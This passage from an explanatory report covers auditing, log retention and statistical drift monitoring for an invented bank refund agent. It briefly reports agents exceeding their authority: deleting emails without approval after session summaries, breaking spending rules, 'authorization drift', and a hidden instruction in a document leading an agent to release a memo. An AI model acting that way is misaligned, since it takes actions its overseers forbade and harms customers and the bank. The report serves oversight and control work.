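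Repeated runs are still useful for estimating how often the agent makes a certain choice. Staff should connect the agent to the stored tool results and not to the live systems, or the test could issue real refunds. This works until the agent takes a step it did not take in the original run. If it asks for a new document, for example, there is no stored result, and staff have to stop the test or supply one. If they supply one, the rest of the run tests a hypothetical case.

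One part of the process should be exactly reproducible. Szpruch and colleagues require that fixed rules decide whether each step may proceed, written as

f: S × Θ → {0, 1}

where S is the set of recorded states and Θ is the set of limits in force. The result is 1 if the rule allows the step and 0 if it does not. An auditor who enters a total of $640, a matching approval and a limit of $500 must get 1, on any computer and in any year. If the approval is missing, the result must be 0. This confirms that the payment system applied the rule correctly. It does not explain why the agent proposed a refund, because the language model made that choice.

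Szpruch and colleagues list "replayability" among the controls for high-impact agents, and FINOS describes basic logs as enough to reproduce problems in a test environment. A bank can offer to replay the recorded steps and recompute the checks for its examiner, but it should not promise that the model would choose the same steps again.

### The agent's written reasoning

Many agents write down reasons before they act. The dispute agent might write, "The tracking page shows delivery to another postcode, so I will propose a refund." This stated reason is weak evidence of what caused the refund.

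The model produces such explanations as it produces all its text, by continuing what it has received, so they may not list what influenced the decision. The customer's angry tone might have made a refund more likely, while the model mentioned only the tracking page because people normally justify refunds that way. The explanation would be true and plausible, but an investigator who relied on it would miss the real fault.

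An agent's stated reasoning may also be an accurate account of a false belief. In one example from Szpruch and colleagues, a document contains a hidden instruction stating that the credit committee has approved a memo. An agent that believes this may write that it is releasing the memo because the committee approved it. Only the approval system's records can show that no approval existed.

Staff can test a stated reason by changing the fact it cites. They might run the desk claim 100 times as it was and 100 times with a tracking page that shows delivery to the right address. If the agent proposes a refund in 96 of the original runs and 93 of the altered ones, the postcode made little difference, even if the agent cited it. If it proposes a refund in only 8 of the altered runs, the postcode clearly matters. This test gives far better evidence than the written reason, but it shows the agent's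 general tendency and cannot establish what caused its decision in a particular past run.

FINOS gives written reasoning a larger role. It describes four levels of record-keeping:

| FINOS level | What the bank keeps | Suggested for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Basic security logs and a written justification for keeping so little | Low-stakes uses where leaks are the greater risk |
| 1 | Inputs, tool calls and outcomes | Moderate stakes, or development and testing |
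| 2 | Also reasoning that the agent writes before each tool call | Customer-facing and regulated decisions |
| 3 | Also full context and tamper-evident records | High-risk payments and fully autonomous systems |

The dispute agent would probably belong at level 3. Having the agent write its reasons before a call is sensible, because it cannot then tailor them to the result. But the order of the levels is questionable, because a bank at level 2 pays for extra reasoning text before it has protected its records against tampering. In a dispute, a protected list of the agent's tool calls would be much more useful than an unprotected list with reasons attached.

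FINOS acknowledges that some suppliers hide their models' internal reasoning, so banks using those models cannot capture all of it. It tells these banks to document the limitation and says they cannot fully reach level 3. This gap matters less than it seems, because the reasoning can prove little.

The bank should still keep whatever reasoning it receives, as a lead for investigators. If the agent writes that it doesn't need to open the evidence because the customer sounds upset, staff know where to start investigating. But in letters to customers, the bank should give reasons it can check against its records, such as the delivery postcode and the clause of the refund policy.

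### How long to keep the records

No single retention period applies to all of a bank's agents. The period depends on what the agent does and which part of the group runs it:

| Rule | Scope | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk AI systems | No period: the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Providers of high-risk systems | At least six months |
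| AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use high-risk systems | At least six months |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | US broker-dealers | Six years for core books and records, three for many communications |
| Regulation B | US credit applications | 25 months after notice of the decision for consumers, usually 12 for small businesses |
| Regulation Z | US consumer credit, including card disputes | Two years for evidence of compliance |

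The AI Act's duties begin on 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. These duties do not cover the dispute agent. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires users to keep only the logs "under their control". A bank whose supplier holds the logs could therefore comply with this article and still have no logs to show a customer, unless its contract gives it a copy.

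Logs must be kept for at least six months, and for a period that suits the system's purpose. Six months would be too short for the auditor in IBM's account, who asks once 12 months have passed. Banks that provide such systems must also keep the logs with the documentation that EU financial law already requires, according to the text of Article 19 at artificialintelligenceact.eu. The copy of Article 26 published by Cyberday, which sells compliance software, has the same rule for banks that use such systems.

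It is less clear whether Article 12 requires tamper-evident records. Futurium's contributor thinks that in practice it does, and FINOS considers its levels 0 and 1 insufficient for high-risk systems. But FINOS summarises the article as a duty to make automatic recording possible and to support monitoring, and a plain log of tool calls might meet that wording. Neither source has the authority to settle the question, but a bank has good reasons to protect its records either way.

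The US securities rule covers firms that trade securities for customers or themselves. It would apply to an agent at the bank's brokerage subsidiary, but not to card disputes. *Control 2.6* recommends write-once storage for six years and warns that the analytics in Microsoft's agent products do not meet the rule's storage standard. *Control 2.13* sets separate retention labels of three years for communications and six for books and records. Since 2023 the rule has also accepted systems where records can be changed, as long as the firm can recreate the original.

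Regulation B requires a lender to keep the application, the information used to evaluate it and the notice of the decision for 25 months. If an agent helped to decide on a loan, the lender may therefore have to keep the documents the agent read for that long. The dispute agent makes no such decisions, so the relevant minimum for credit cards is the two years under Regulation Z.

### Storage and privacy

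Storing the records is cheap. At an assumed 20 KB per tool call, the invented agent's 16,000 calls a day produce 320 MB. Over seven years, that is about 41 million records and 0.8 TB, which would fit on one ordinary disk. Three copies would take about 2.5 TB.

Merchants' files need more space. If the agent opens a 2 MB file in 1,990 cases a day, the files add about 4 GB a day and 10 TB over seven years. Storing them is a minor expense for an agent of this size. FINOS warns that detailed logging produces enormous amounts of data and raises costs considerably, but here the larger cost is probably the extra text the model generates to write out its reasoning.

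Privacy is a much better reason for the bank to keep less data. Seven years of records would cover about 5.1 million disputes, including details of what people bought, where they live and sometimes why they are short of money. National Law Review warns that AI tools may retain sensitive customer information and later reproduce it. Morrison Foerster report that the OCC treats prompts and logs as new data that a bank may need to govern, and includes minimisation, retention and deletion among its privacy considerations.

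The EU's General Data Protection Regulation bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than their purpose requires, but it sets no general number of years. Customers can ask for deletion, but a bank may refuse where it needs the data to meet a legal duty or defend a legal claim. The AI Act's six-month minimum retention period applies only where other law, particularly data-protection law, does not provide otherwise. A bank that wants to keep full transcripts for seven years therefore needs a reason beyond the AI Act.

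Keeping the sensitive parts for a shorter period resolves much of the conflict. The invented bank could keep customers' messages and merchants' files for two years, which reduces the files from 10 TB to about 3 TB. For seven years, it could keep a bare record of each step, containing the case number, release, amount, checks, approval and time. This record would still be personal data, because the case number can be traced to a customer, but a thief could do less with it. After two years, the bank could still prove that a person had approved the $640 before the agent posted it, but could no longer show what was on the delivery confirmation.

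Deleting part of a record would normally break the hash chain. To avoid this, the bank can store the customer's message separately and put only the message's fingerprint in the chain. The fingerprint stays when the bank deletes the message, so the chain remains valid. But if the content is guessable, someone could recover it from the fingerprint by trying every possibility. A computer can try every amount up to $10,000 in whole cents, a million possibilities, almost at once. The software should therefore add a long random number to the content before calculating the fingerprint, and delete that number together with the content.

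Write-once storage creates a similar difficulty, because if everything is locked for seven years, nothing can be deleted after two. The bank can either set a retention period for each type of record before writing it, or encrypt the contents of each case with a separate key and destroy the key when the contents are due for deletion. The second method leaves unreadable data in the store, so the bank should check beforehand whether its data-protection regulator accepts this as deletion.

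The bank also has to stop scheduled deletion when a dispute or investigation begins. The National Law Review advises banks to make sure they can preserve prompts and activity logs after an incident. When the desk merchant complains, for example, the bank should stop deleting records for case D-1047, including the delivery confirmation, until the complaint and any lawsuit are over.

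## Why agents change after approval and how much

At approval, the hypothetical dispute agent decided 0.5% of cases without opening the merchant's evidence. Suppose the rate is now 1.5%, although the bank has approved no new release. The language model's supplier may have updated it, somebody at the bank may have edited a document, or customers may have learned what to write. The bank needs to know the cause to choose the right response. It would return to an older model in the first case, restore the document in the second and investigate the customers in the third.

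| Cause | Mechanism | Typical sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The provider updates the model | The same text leads to different steps | A sudden change across many types of claim, including prepared test claims |
| Staff edit the instructions | The model receives different directions | A sudden change that starts with one of the bank's own edits |
| A document or tool changes | The agent reads different text or gets errors | A change only in cases that use that document or tool, often with more retries |
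| Memory builds up | Notes from earlier cases influence later ones | A slow change that disappears when staff empty the memory |
| Software summarises a long session | A rule drops out of the text the model receives | Broken rules late in long runs, after a summary |
| Customers or fraudsters adapt | Claims contain wording that gets refunds | Live rates move while results on prepared claims stay the same |

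These signs can mislead. For example, if a provider moves its servers to a new model a few at a time, the change will look gradual, like one caused by a build-up of memory.

### Changes by the model's provider

Most banks that use an outside model send text to the provider's servers and get text back. The model behind that service may change while its name stays the same. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), the provider may retrain the model to resist new ways of tricking it, replace its hardware, or quietly substitute a compressed version that costs less to run.

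The best-known study of such changes, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, on the same questions. In the first version of the paper, the researchers asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

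But all 500 numbers in the first test were prime. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* describes a second test with 500 numbers that were not prime. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime", and both mostly did so without checking for divisors. A bank that tests its agent only on valid claims could make the same mistake, because an agent that began to refund everybody would get a perfect score.

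Chen and colleagues have since added 500 non-primes to their test, and the fall is now from 84.0% to 51.1%. The average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four because the June version did not follow the instruction to reason step by step. The newsletter also objected that the study checked whether the models' code would run as delivered, not whether it was correct. The June version lost marks for adding explanatory text around the code.

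AI as Normal Technology concludes that the models' behaviour had changed but that the study did not show any loss of ability. This distinction matters less to a bank than to a researcher, because if the software around the dispute agent accepts only an amount and the model starts adding a polite sentence, the refund fails however capable the model is. The study compared two versions that OpenAI offered under separate names, so it does not show how often providers change a model without telling customers.

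Chauvin and colleagues offer better evidence on that question. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and some providers return these probabilities. The researchers sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 live endpoints (addresses at which a provider offers a particular model) and checked whether the probabilities had shifted. In more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, at seven of the ten providers. The rate was about 2.2 changes a year per endpoint hosted by Fireworks and 0.8 per endpoint hosted by Chutes.

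Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The method only works where a provider returns probabilities, so this doesn't show that closed models are more stable. The researchers also could not tell whether a change came from a new model or new server software, or whether it would have altered any decision.

However, server software alone can change a model's output. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites a fault that Anthropic reported in September 2025, in which an error in compiled software made its Claude models produce random anomalies. Fixing the model version would not have protected a customer against this fault.

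### Instructions, documents and tools

The provider can change an agent's instructions, as can the bank. In 2025, altered instructions reached users of the Grok model on X in three incidents. According to Chauvin and colleagues, xAI, which makes Grok, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. At the invented bank, an employee who wanted to shorten the queue might add "settle simple claims quickly" to the agent's instructions, and the agent might then open less evidence.

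Tools can change an agent's behaviour even when the text it receives from the bank stays the same. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) describes how another system may change its data format or start to refuse requests above a certain rate, and how engineers then blame the model. Suppose the system that stores merchants' evidence begins to time out on 1% of requests. Opening the evidence is optional, so the agent carries on without it. That adds about 20 cases a day to the usual 10, which is enough to explain the whole rise from 0.5% to 1.5%. The failed requests would appear in the audit trail but not in a chart of the agent's choices.

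Attempts to save money can have similar effects. Vinay mentions shortening long texts, falling back on weaker models and reusing stored answers, any of which can reduce accuracy without setting off an alarm. For instance, if the bank's engineers cut merchants' files to ten pages, the agent would still open the evidence as often as before but would miss a delivery receipt on page 12.

### Memory and the "Agent Drift" simulation

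Some agents keep notes from one case to the next. Suppose the dispute agent opens three useless files from one merchant and notes that this merchant's evidence is not worth opening. It then stops opening the merchant's files, so it never sees a useful one that would correct the note. The agent's behaviour has changed, although its model, instructions and tools are still the ones the bank approved.

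Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, claims that agents deteriorate in this way over long periods of use, and proposes an Agent Stability Index to measure it. The index combines 12 measures in four groups:

ASI = 0.30 × C + 0.25 × T + 0.25 × I + 0.20 × B

Here *C* is response consistency, *T* is tool use, *I* is coordination between agents and *B* covers output length, errors and human intervention. Each is the average of three measures, scaled so that 1 means perfectly stable. Rath calculates the index over windows of 50 interactions and reports drift when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

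All 847 workflows in the paper were simulated, as were the labels marking correct answers. The limitations section obscures this by describing the data as coming from enterprise applications in financial services, with observation windows of up to 18 months. In the simulation, the share of tasks that succeed falls from 87.3% in stable systems to 50.6% in drifting ones. The 50.6% follows from the simulation's assumptions and isn't evidence of how often or how badly real agents drift.

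Part of the result is also circular, because Rath classifies systems as stable or drifting using an index that includes the rate of human intervention, and then reports that drifting systems need more human intervention.

The index would be a poor alarm for a bank. If the dispute agent's use of tools changed completely, so that *T* fell from 1 to 0, and everything else stayed perfect, the index would be exactly 0.75. That is not below the threshold, so the bank would get no alarm. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) avoids this by reporting each measure separately instead of combining them into one score.

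Some evidence from real sessions suggests that models change as a conversation grows. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that models from ten organisations lost some of their usual manner during long programming sessions. However, the comparison between models rests mainly on one representative session, and the size of the effect varied with the model used to judge it. The finding is about how the models wrote, so it gives little reason to expect a particular change in how an agent decides refunds.

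### Rules lost when software summarises a session

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. As a session approaches that limit, the software around the model usually replaces the older text with a summary, a step engineers call compaction. The summary normally keeps the task and the progress so far. If it leaves out a rule, the model continues the task without that rule.

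In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user said so. Once a session passed 100,000 tokens, the software summarised it, and a scripted message told the agent to continue without approving any deletions. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted no emails before the summary but deleted some in 30 sessions afterwards.

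The summary kept the instruction in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of those. It deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing. When the user repeated the instruction after the summary, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13.

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into long conversations and found that summaries kept 17% of them on average. Some of those conversations were unrelated chats joined together, which may have made the instructions harder to recognise as important. But the researchers also tested 126 constraints already present in records of coding agents at work, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

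Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay* (a different Chen from the 2023 study), tested company rules of the kind a bank might use, including a spending limit. The tests gave an agent a rule, then a long stretch of harmless work, then a request that would break the rule. Seven models each went through 27 such episodes under each condition, with simulated tools:

| What the agent received | Episodes in which it broke the rule |
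| --- | --- |
| The full text, including the rule | 0% |
| A summary of the earlier text | 30% |
| No rule at any point | 47% |

Summarising raised violations by 50 percentage points for company rules such as "no purchases above $100", but by only 6 points for general safety norms such as not destroying a live database. Training makes models reluctant to do some obviously harmful things, but it does not teach them a bank's arbitrary $500 limit, which they can follow only while it is in the text.

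The rise in violations also depended on where the rule appeared. Violations did not rise when the rule was in the system message, a block of standing instructions that the software did not summarise. They rose by 50 points when the rule came in a user's message and by 45 when it came from memory.

In another of Chen's tests, an agent built on the model GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of episodes when GLM-5.1 also wrote the summary, and in 53% when a DeepSeek model wrote it. Changing only the summarising model may therefore affect how well a bank's agent follows rules, so the release number should cover that model too.

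Chen got the 30% figure by forcing the software to write very short summaries, so it is not an estimate for agents in ordinary use. When summaries could be up to 300 words long, 88% of the rules survived and the violation rate was 7%. But repeated summarising raised the violation rate, which reached 78% after four rounds.

Tests of whether an agent finishes its task can miss that it has lost some of its instructions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that models' task scores hardly changed when software summarised their sessions. In real programming sessions, though, the summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid six times as often as instructions about what to build. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) reports that every model family tested lost rules.

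Whether this affects the dispute agent depends on how the bank sets up its sessions. At the 20 KB per tool call assumed for the audit trail, a case of eight calls comes to roughly 40,000 tokens. If each case starts a new session and the software summarises at 100,000 tokens, most cases will never reach that point. If the agent works through the whole queue in one session, the first summary comes during the third case. Chen also cites reports of software that summarises after only 5,000 to 20,000 tokens to save money, which would trigger a summary within a single case.

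The payment system would still reject a $640 credit without an approval, but a supervisor's message such as "hand over every claim from this merchant until I say otherwise" could be lost in a summary. Chen got much better results by storing such rules separately and adding them back after every summary, as did Wang and colleagues. This method cut Chen's violation rate to 0% using about 47 tokens, and Wang and colleagues kept more than 90% of the instructions.

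### Customers who learn what works

A dishonest customer can send the dispute agent several small claims with different wording and see which ones it pays. If the refusal letters mention a delivery record, the customer also learns to pick merchants that don't keep delivery records. The bank would see more refunds on certain types of claim, often with similar wording from customers with no obvious connection.

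When customers adapt to a bank's agent by making false claims, the change is concept drift at first. It can become behavioural drift if the bank lets the agent search past cases for guidance. Each false claim that succeeds then becomes an example the agent can use when judging later claims, and the agent may grow more generous towards all customers, honest or dishonest. None of the studies discussed here measured how quickly customers adapt to a bank's agent.

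### Ordinary variation between runs

An unchanged agent will still act differently from one run to the next. Even when engineers set the randomness in a model's word choice to zero, its answers can vary because servers process requests from several customers together, and the mix slightly alters the arithmetic. Khatchadourian and Franco cite an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 identical requests at that setting produced 80 different answers.

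*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the example of an agent that approves the same refund request in three out of five attempts. If the chance of approval is 60% every time, two runs of the unchanged agent will disagree in 48% of cases (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). An employee who tries one refund request before and after a model update and gets two different answers has therefore learned almost nothing about the update.

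*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) distinguishes the order in which an agent calls its tools from the details it enters, such as an amount or a search term. The order varied less between repeated runs. Across six models and 19 tasks, similarity averaged about 0.87 for the order and 0.69 for the details, according to *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026).

An agent's average score can also stay steady while its results on individual tests change. In *AgentLens* (2026), one coding agent took the same 32 tests five times. Its overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but on 16 of the tests it passed in some runs and failed in others.

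Khatchadourian and Franco ran five models on financial tasks, 480 times in total, with 16 runs in each condition. The models answered questions about banks' annual filings and wrote client summaries and database queries. With randomness set to zero, two small models gave identical output every time, while the output of the largest, GPT-OSS-120B, was identical in only 12.5% of runs. On the questions about filings, two other models were consistent in 75% and 56% of runs.

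The two researchers conclude that small models suit regulated work better, which goes well beyond their evidence. They tested only one model of the largest size, and their main measure required outputs to match character for character, so "a refund of $640" and "a $640 refund" would count as different. An agent could also score well on this measure by giving the same wrong answer every time. Both researchers work at IBM, which makes one of the two models that scored 100%.

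*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) repeated two synthetic financial workflows with 12 configurations and found that the measured consistency of the same runs depended on whether one compared the decisions, the set of tools or their order. A bank that reports its agent as "95% consistent" should therefore state what it compared.

The word "drift" causes further confusion because papers use it for different problems. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) uses it for variation in models that nobody has changed. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses it for agents that exceed their authority during a task. This overstepping was very consistent. When an agent overstepped at least once in four attempts at a task, it did so in about 83–86% of the attempts on average. A fault like that would already be in the dispute agent's baseline on the day of approval.

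The agent in the invented example averaged 10 cases without evidence a day at approval. A single day with 14 needs no explanation, but several days in a row with around 30 do.

None of these studies followed an agent in live use at a bank. Those closest to finance used public filings, invented data or simulations. Chauvin and colleagues monitored live endpoints, but the models they covered lacked the tools and instructions that would make them agents. The studies show that the main technical causes of drift are real, but they don't give a typical rate for a bank's agent, so a bank has to get that figure from its own records.

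### What a bank can get from its provider

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, tell the public about changes to their models. All nine use version labels, but only five document a version that customers can hold fixed, and only two publish a central list of which version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while it replaced the model behind it several times. No provider published enough for outsiders to verify that it serves the same model it tested. The study covers only public information, and a large bank may be able to negotiate better terms.

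The invented bank might ask for the following:

| Term | Request | Remaining gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed version | The model in release 7 stays available for 12 months | Server software and content filters may still change |
| Notice | 60 days' warning of planned changes, and same-day notice of urgent ones | The provider cannot announce a fault it has not noticed |
| Logs | The exact version and time with every answer, and a record of changes | The bank has to trust the version label |
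| Testing | Written permission to run test claims every day | Tests cover only the claims the bank thought of |

Permission to test is easy to overlook. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking or certain competitive uses in their terms, which could discourage independent tests.

If the provider runs the whole agent and not just the model, Mayer Brown advise putting any expansion of the agent's access or autonomy through a change-control procedure. For higher-risk uses, they also suggest a compromise in which the bank could claim against the provider only for material breaches of the agent's limits, but the provider would have to report every breach. This would suit the dispute agent, because a single unapproved $640 credit is a small loss but may be the first sign of a larger fault.

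Fixing the model version only postpones the change, because providers eventually withdraw old models. In 2023, OpenAI kept its fixed versions for only a few months, according to *AI as Normal Technology*. The main benefit of fixing the version is that the bank can choose when to change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that customers treat a new model like any other software update and block it until it passes their tests. For the dispute agent, the old version must therefore stay available long enough to run the prepared claims, measure a ten-day live baseline and switch back if the results are bad.

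A bank that gets none of these terms can still keep its own copy of everything it sends and receives, and check for changes itself. Running 500 prepared claims every day would increase the dispute agent's workload by a quarter. The hourly one-letter test by Chauvin and colleagues would cost about $0.14 a year at the price of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, so the bank could use it to decide when to run the full set. The test would miss some changes, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, return the necessary probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's text, and tests it on 131 endpoints.

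The bank could also run an open-weight model on its own servers, where nobody outside the bank can replace it. Renting the same model from a hosting company would not give this protection, as the 34 suspected changes to such models show. If the bank can neither keep the version fixed nor detect a change, it should remove the agent's permission to post credits and let it only recommend them to staff.

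## Detecting drift statistically

At approval, the hypothetical dispute agent decided about 10 cases a day without opening the merchant's evidence. Chance alone would make the count 5 on some days and 16 on others. The bank needs a rule that doesn't trigger an alert for this variation but triggers one quickly when the average rises to 30. Statisticians have studied such rules since the 1920s, originally to detect when the quality of a factory's products had fallen.

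Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that the same methods suit language models in daily use. The article is a commentary for a statistics journal and contains no experiments. It treats each interaction as a record of what the model received, what it produced and what feedback followed. For the dispute agent, these would be the claim and account data, the steps and the letter, and the approver's answer or a later complaint. The analyst reduces each interaction to a score, keeps the scores in order, and raises an alarm at

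τ = the first t at which W(Z₁, …, Zₜ) > b

where *Z* is the score, *W* is a statistic that combines the scores so far and *b* is the threshold. The analyst sets *b* according to how many false alarms the bank can tolerate. Xie does not recommend any one score, so the bank has to choose what to measure.

### What to measure in each run

The audit trail already contains the data for most of the useful measures:

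| Measure | What the bank calculates | Drift it could reveal (invented) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools used | Share of runs that call each tool | The agent looks up past payments less often |
| Order of calls | How often each call follows each other call | The agent reads the policy before the evidence, not after |
| Length | Calls per run, including retries | The average rises from 8 to 11 |
| Handovers | Share of cases passed to a person | The agent keeps cases in which customers threaten to sue |
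| Refusals | Share of claims refused, by type | The agent refuses more claims for missing parcels |
| Overrides | Share of proposals that a person rejects | Approvers reject 8% of refunds, up from 3% |
| Approvals | Share of cases sent for approval, and share of refunds just under $500 | Refunds begin to cluster at $490 |
| Evidence | Share of cases decided without the merchant's evidence | The share rises from 0.5% to 1.5% |
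| Customer groups | Refusals and refunds for similar claims in each group | Customers who write poor English get fewer refunds |

Szpruch and colleagues want banks to count near misses, such as refunds just under $500, because a rise in them may show that a control is weakening.

A statistical test of outcomes alone, such as approval rates, can miss changes in an agent's reasons for its decisions. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that always approves 73% of credit applications but begins to approve them for different reasons, which a fraudster could exploit.

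Rath calls human intervention the ultimate indicator of drift, but the override rate depends on the reviewers as well as the agent. If tired reviewers accept everything, overrides can fall even as the agent gets worse, so the bank should also track how long reviewers spend on each case.

### Comparing sequences of steps

The simplest way to compare runs is to count tool calls. Rath compares the counts with a chi-squared test, which squares the difference between each actual and expected count, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results. For one day's use of evidence, the sum is (30 − 10)² / 10 + (1,970 − 1,990)² / 1,990, or about 40. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.8 on only one day in 20, so the change is clearly not due to chance.

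Counts of tool calls don't record their order. If the agent posts a credit before requesting approval, it still makes one call of each kind, so the chi-squared value doesn't change. Counts can also miss new tools. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that counts only the tools in its training data, so a run made up entirely of unfamiliar tools produces only zeros. An alert for any action with a baseline of zero would catch such a run.

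Edit distance takes order into account. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into another. Compared with the eight-call run for the $640 claim, some variations would score as follows:

| Variation | Edit distance | How serious it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent looks up the policy twice | 1 | Harmless |
| The agent skips the merchant's evidence | 1 | Allowed, but worth counting |
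| The agent reads the payment before the claim | 2 | Harmless |
| The agent posts the credit before requesting approval | 2 | Serious |

The distance is the same for a harmless change in reading order and an unauthorised payment. An analyst can give some changes more weight, but must decide in advance which ones matter. Counts of consecutive call pairs are easier to interpret, because the analyst can see which pair has become more common. But with eight tools there are 64 possible pairs, and many will be too rare to compare reliably.

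Two runs can also have the same sequence but differ in the details, for example by crediting $64 instead of $640. *DriftGuard* (2026), which studies changes caused by an agent's memory, therefore compares pairs of runs by checking whether the tool changed, whether its arguments changed (such as the amount or the account), and whether the required calls or their order changed. It assesses the consequences separately, because a different action may still lead to the same result. This works well when the bank runs the same test claim twice, but runs on different live claims will differ in their details even without drift.

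### Comparing texts

To compare letters or written reasoning, analysts often use embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. The bank could use it to compare this week's letters with those from the baseline and notice, for instance, that the agent has become more apologetic.

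Embeddings are poor at capturing the decision and the amount, the most important details in a refund letter. Szpruch and colleagues warn that embeddings tend to miss negation and cannot enforce numerical limits. "We have refunded your $640" and "We have not refunded your $640" share nearly all their words and may get almost the same embedding. The bank should use fixed rules to extract the decision and the amount from each letter, then compare them with the ledger.

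Grammar can also affect similarity more than content does. In *Nautilus Compass*, Wang (2026; a different Wang from the author of the compaction study) rewrote the reference sentences of a detector for coding agents, turning abstract maxims into first-person descriptions of a task. With the same embedding model, the detector's accuracy rose from chance to a useful level. If the bank gave the dispute agent a new letter template, embeddings might show a large change even though every decision stayed the same.

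*Recursive Governance* proposes embedding an agent's stated reasoning, but treats a shift in the embeddings only as a reason for review, which is sensible because the evidence is weak. The reasoning text is most useful for finding changes that nobody thought to count, though an analyst then has to read some of it.

### A running total of evidence

A daily count discards what happened the day before, so several slightly bad days in a row may never raise an alarm. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total instead. According to Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, Page proposed it in 1954. For an event that either happens or does not,

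Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ), starting from S₀ = 0

zₜ = ln(p₁ / p₀) if the event happens in case *t*

zₜ = ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)) if it does not

Here *p₀* is the baseline rate and *p₁* is the rate the bank wants to detect. Each case adds to the total a measure of how much better *p₁* explains it than *p₀* does. The total never falls below zero, so a long good period cannot hide a later change. The bank raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold *h*.

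For the use of evidence, *p₀* is 0.5%, *p₁* is 1.5% and *h* is 5. A case decided without the evidence adds ln 3, or 1.10, to the total. Every other case subtracts 0.0101, so it takes about 109 of them to offset one decided without the evidence. At the baseline rate, cases decided without the evidence occur once every 200 cases on average, and the total usually returns to zero between them. At 1.5%, they occur about once every 67 cases, and the total tends to climb.

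If the rate has just risen and the 48th case is the first without evidence, the total goes from 0 to 1.10. The next 82 cases are ordinary and reduce it to 0.27, then the 131st case, also without evidence, raises it to 1.37. If others follow at cases 166, 240, 262, 345, 420, 455 and 545, the total reaches 4.95. One more at case 610 takes it to 5.40 and sets off the alarm. By then the agent has decided ten of the 610 cases without evidence, when the bank would expect three at the baseline rate.

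How long this takes varies by chance. An approximation based on the work of the statistician Abraham Wald gives the averages. After the change, the total gains 0.00653 per case on average, before it is held at zero or stopped by an alarm. Without a change, it loses 0.00456 per case. Then

cases until detection ≈ (h + e⁻ʰ − 1) / 0.00653 ≈ 4.007 / 0.00653 ≈ 610

cases between false alarms ≈ (eʰ − h − 1) / 0.00456 ≈ 142.4 / 0.00456 ≈ 31,000

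At 2,000 cases a day, spread evenly around the clock, the bank would detect the change in about seven hours and have a false alarm roughly every 16 days. The population stability index would never raise an alarm for the same change.

Wald's approximation assumes that the total lands exactly on the threshold, but in the example it jumped from below 5 to 5.40. *Real-Time Nonparametric Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Settings* (2018) points out, for a similar test, that ignoring this overshoot can greatly understate the time between false alarms. A fuller calculation for the dispute agent gives about 690 cases until detection (eight hours) and 48,000 between false alarms (24 days). A simpler formula in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) guarantees only that false alarms are on average at least eʰ cases apart, which is 148 here and far too loose a bound to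 be useful for such a rare event.

### Choosing the threshold and the change to look for

A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. By Wald's approximation, the exchange looks like this:

| Threshold | Time until detection | Time between false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 310 cases (4 hours) | 3,500 cases (2 days) |
| 5 | 610 cases (7 hours) | 31,000 cases (16 days) |
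| 7 | 920 cases (11 hours) | 239,000 cases (4 months) |
| 10 | 1,380 cases (17 hours) | 4.8 million cases (6.6 years) |

Raising the threshold by one point delays the alarm by about 150 cases, or just under two hours, and makes false alarms nearly three times as rare. If the bank raised it from 5 to 7, the agent would decide about five more cases without evidence before the alarm. That seems worthwhile if each false alarm takes an analyst half a day to investigate. It would not be worthwhile for actions that do serious harm every time, but the bank should block those rather than wait for a pattern.

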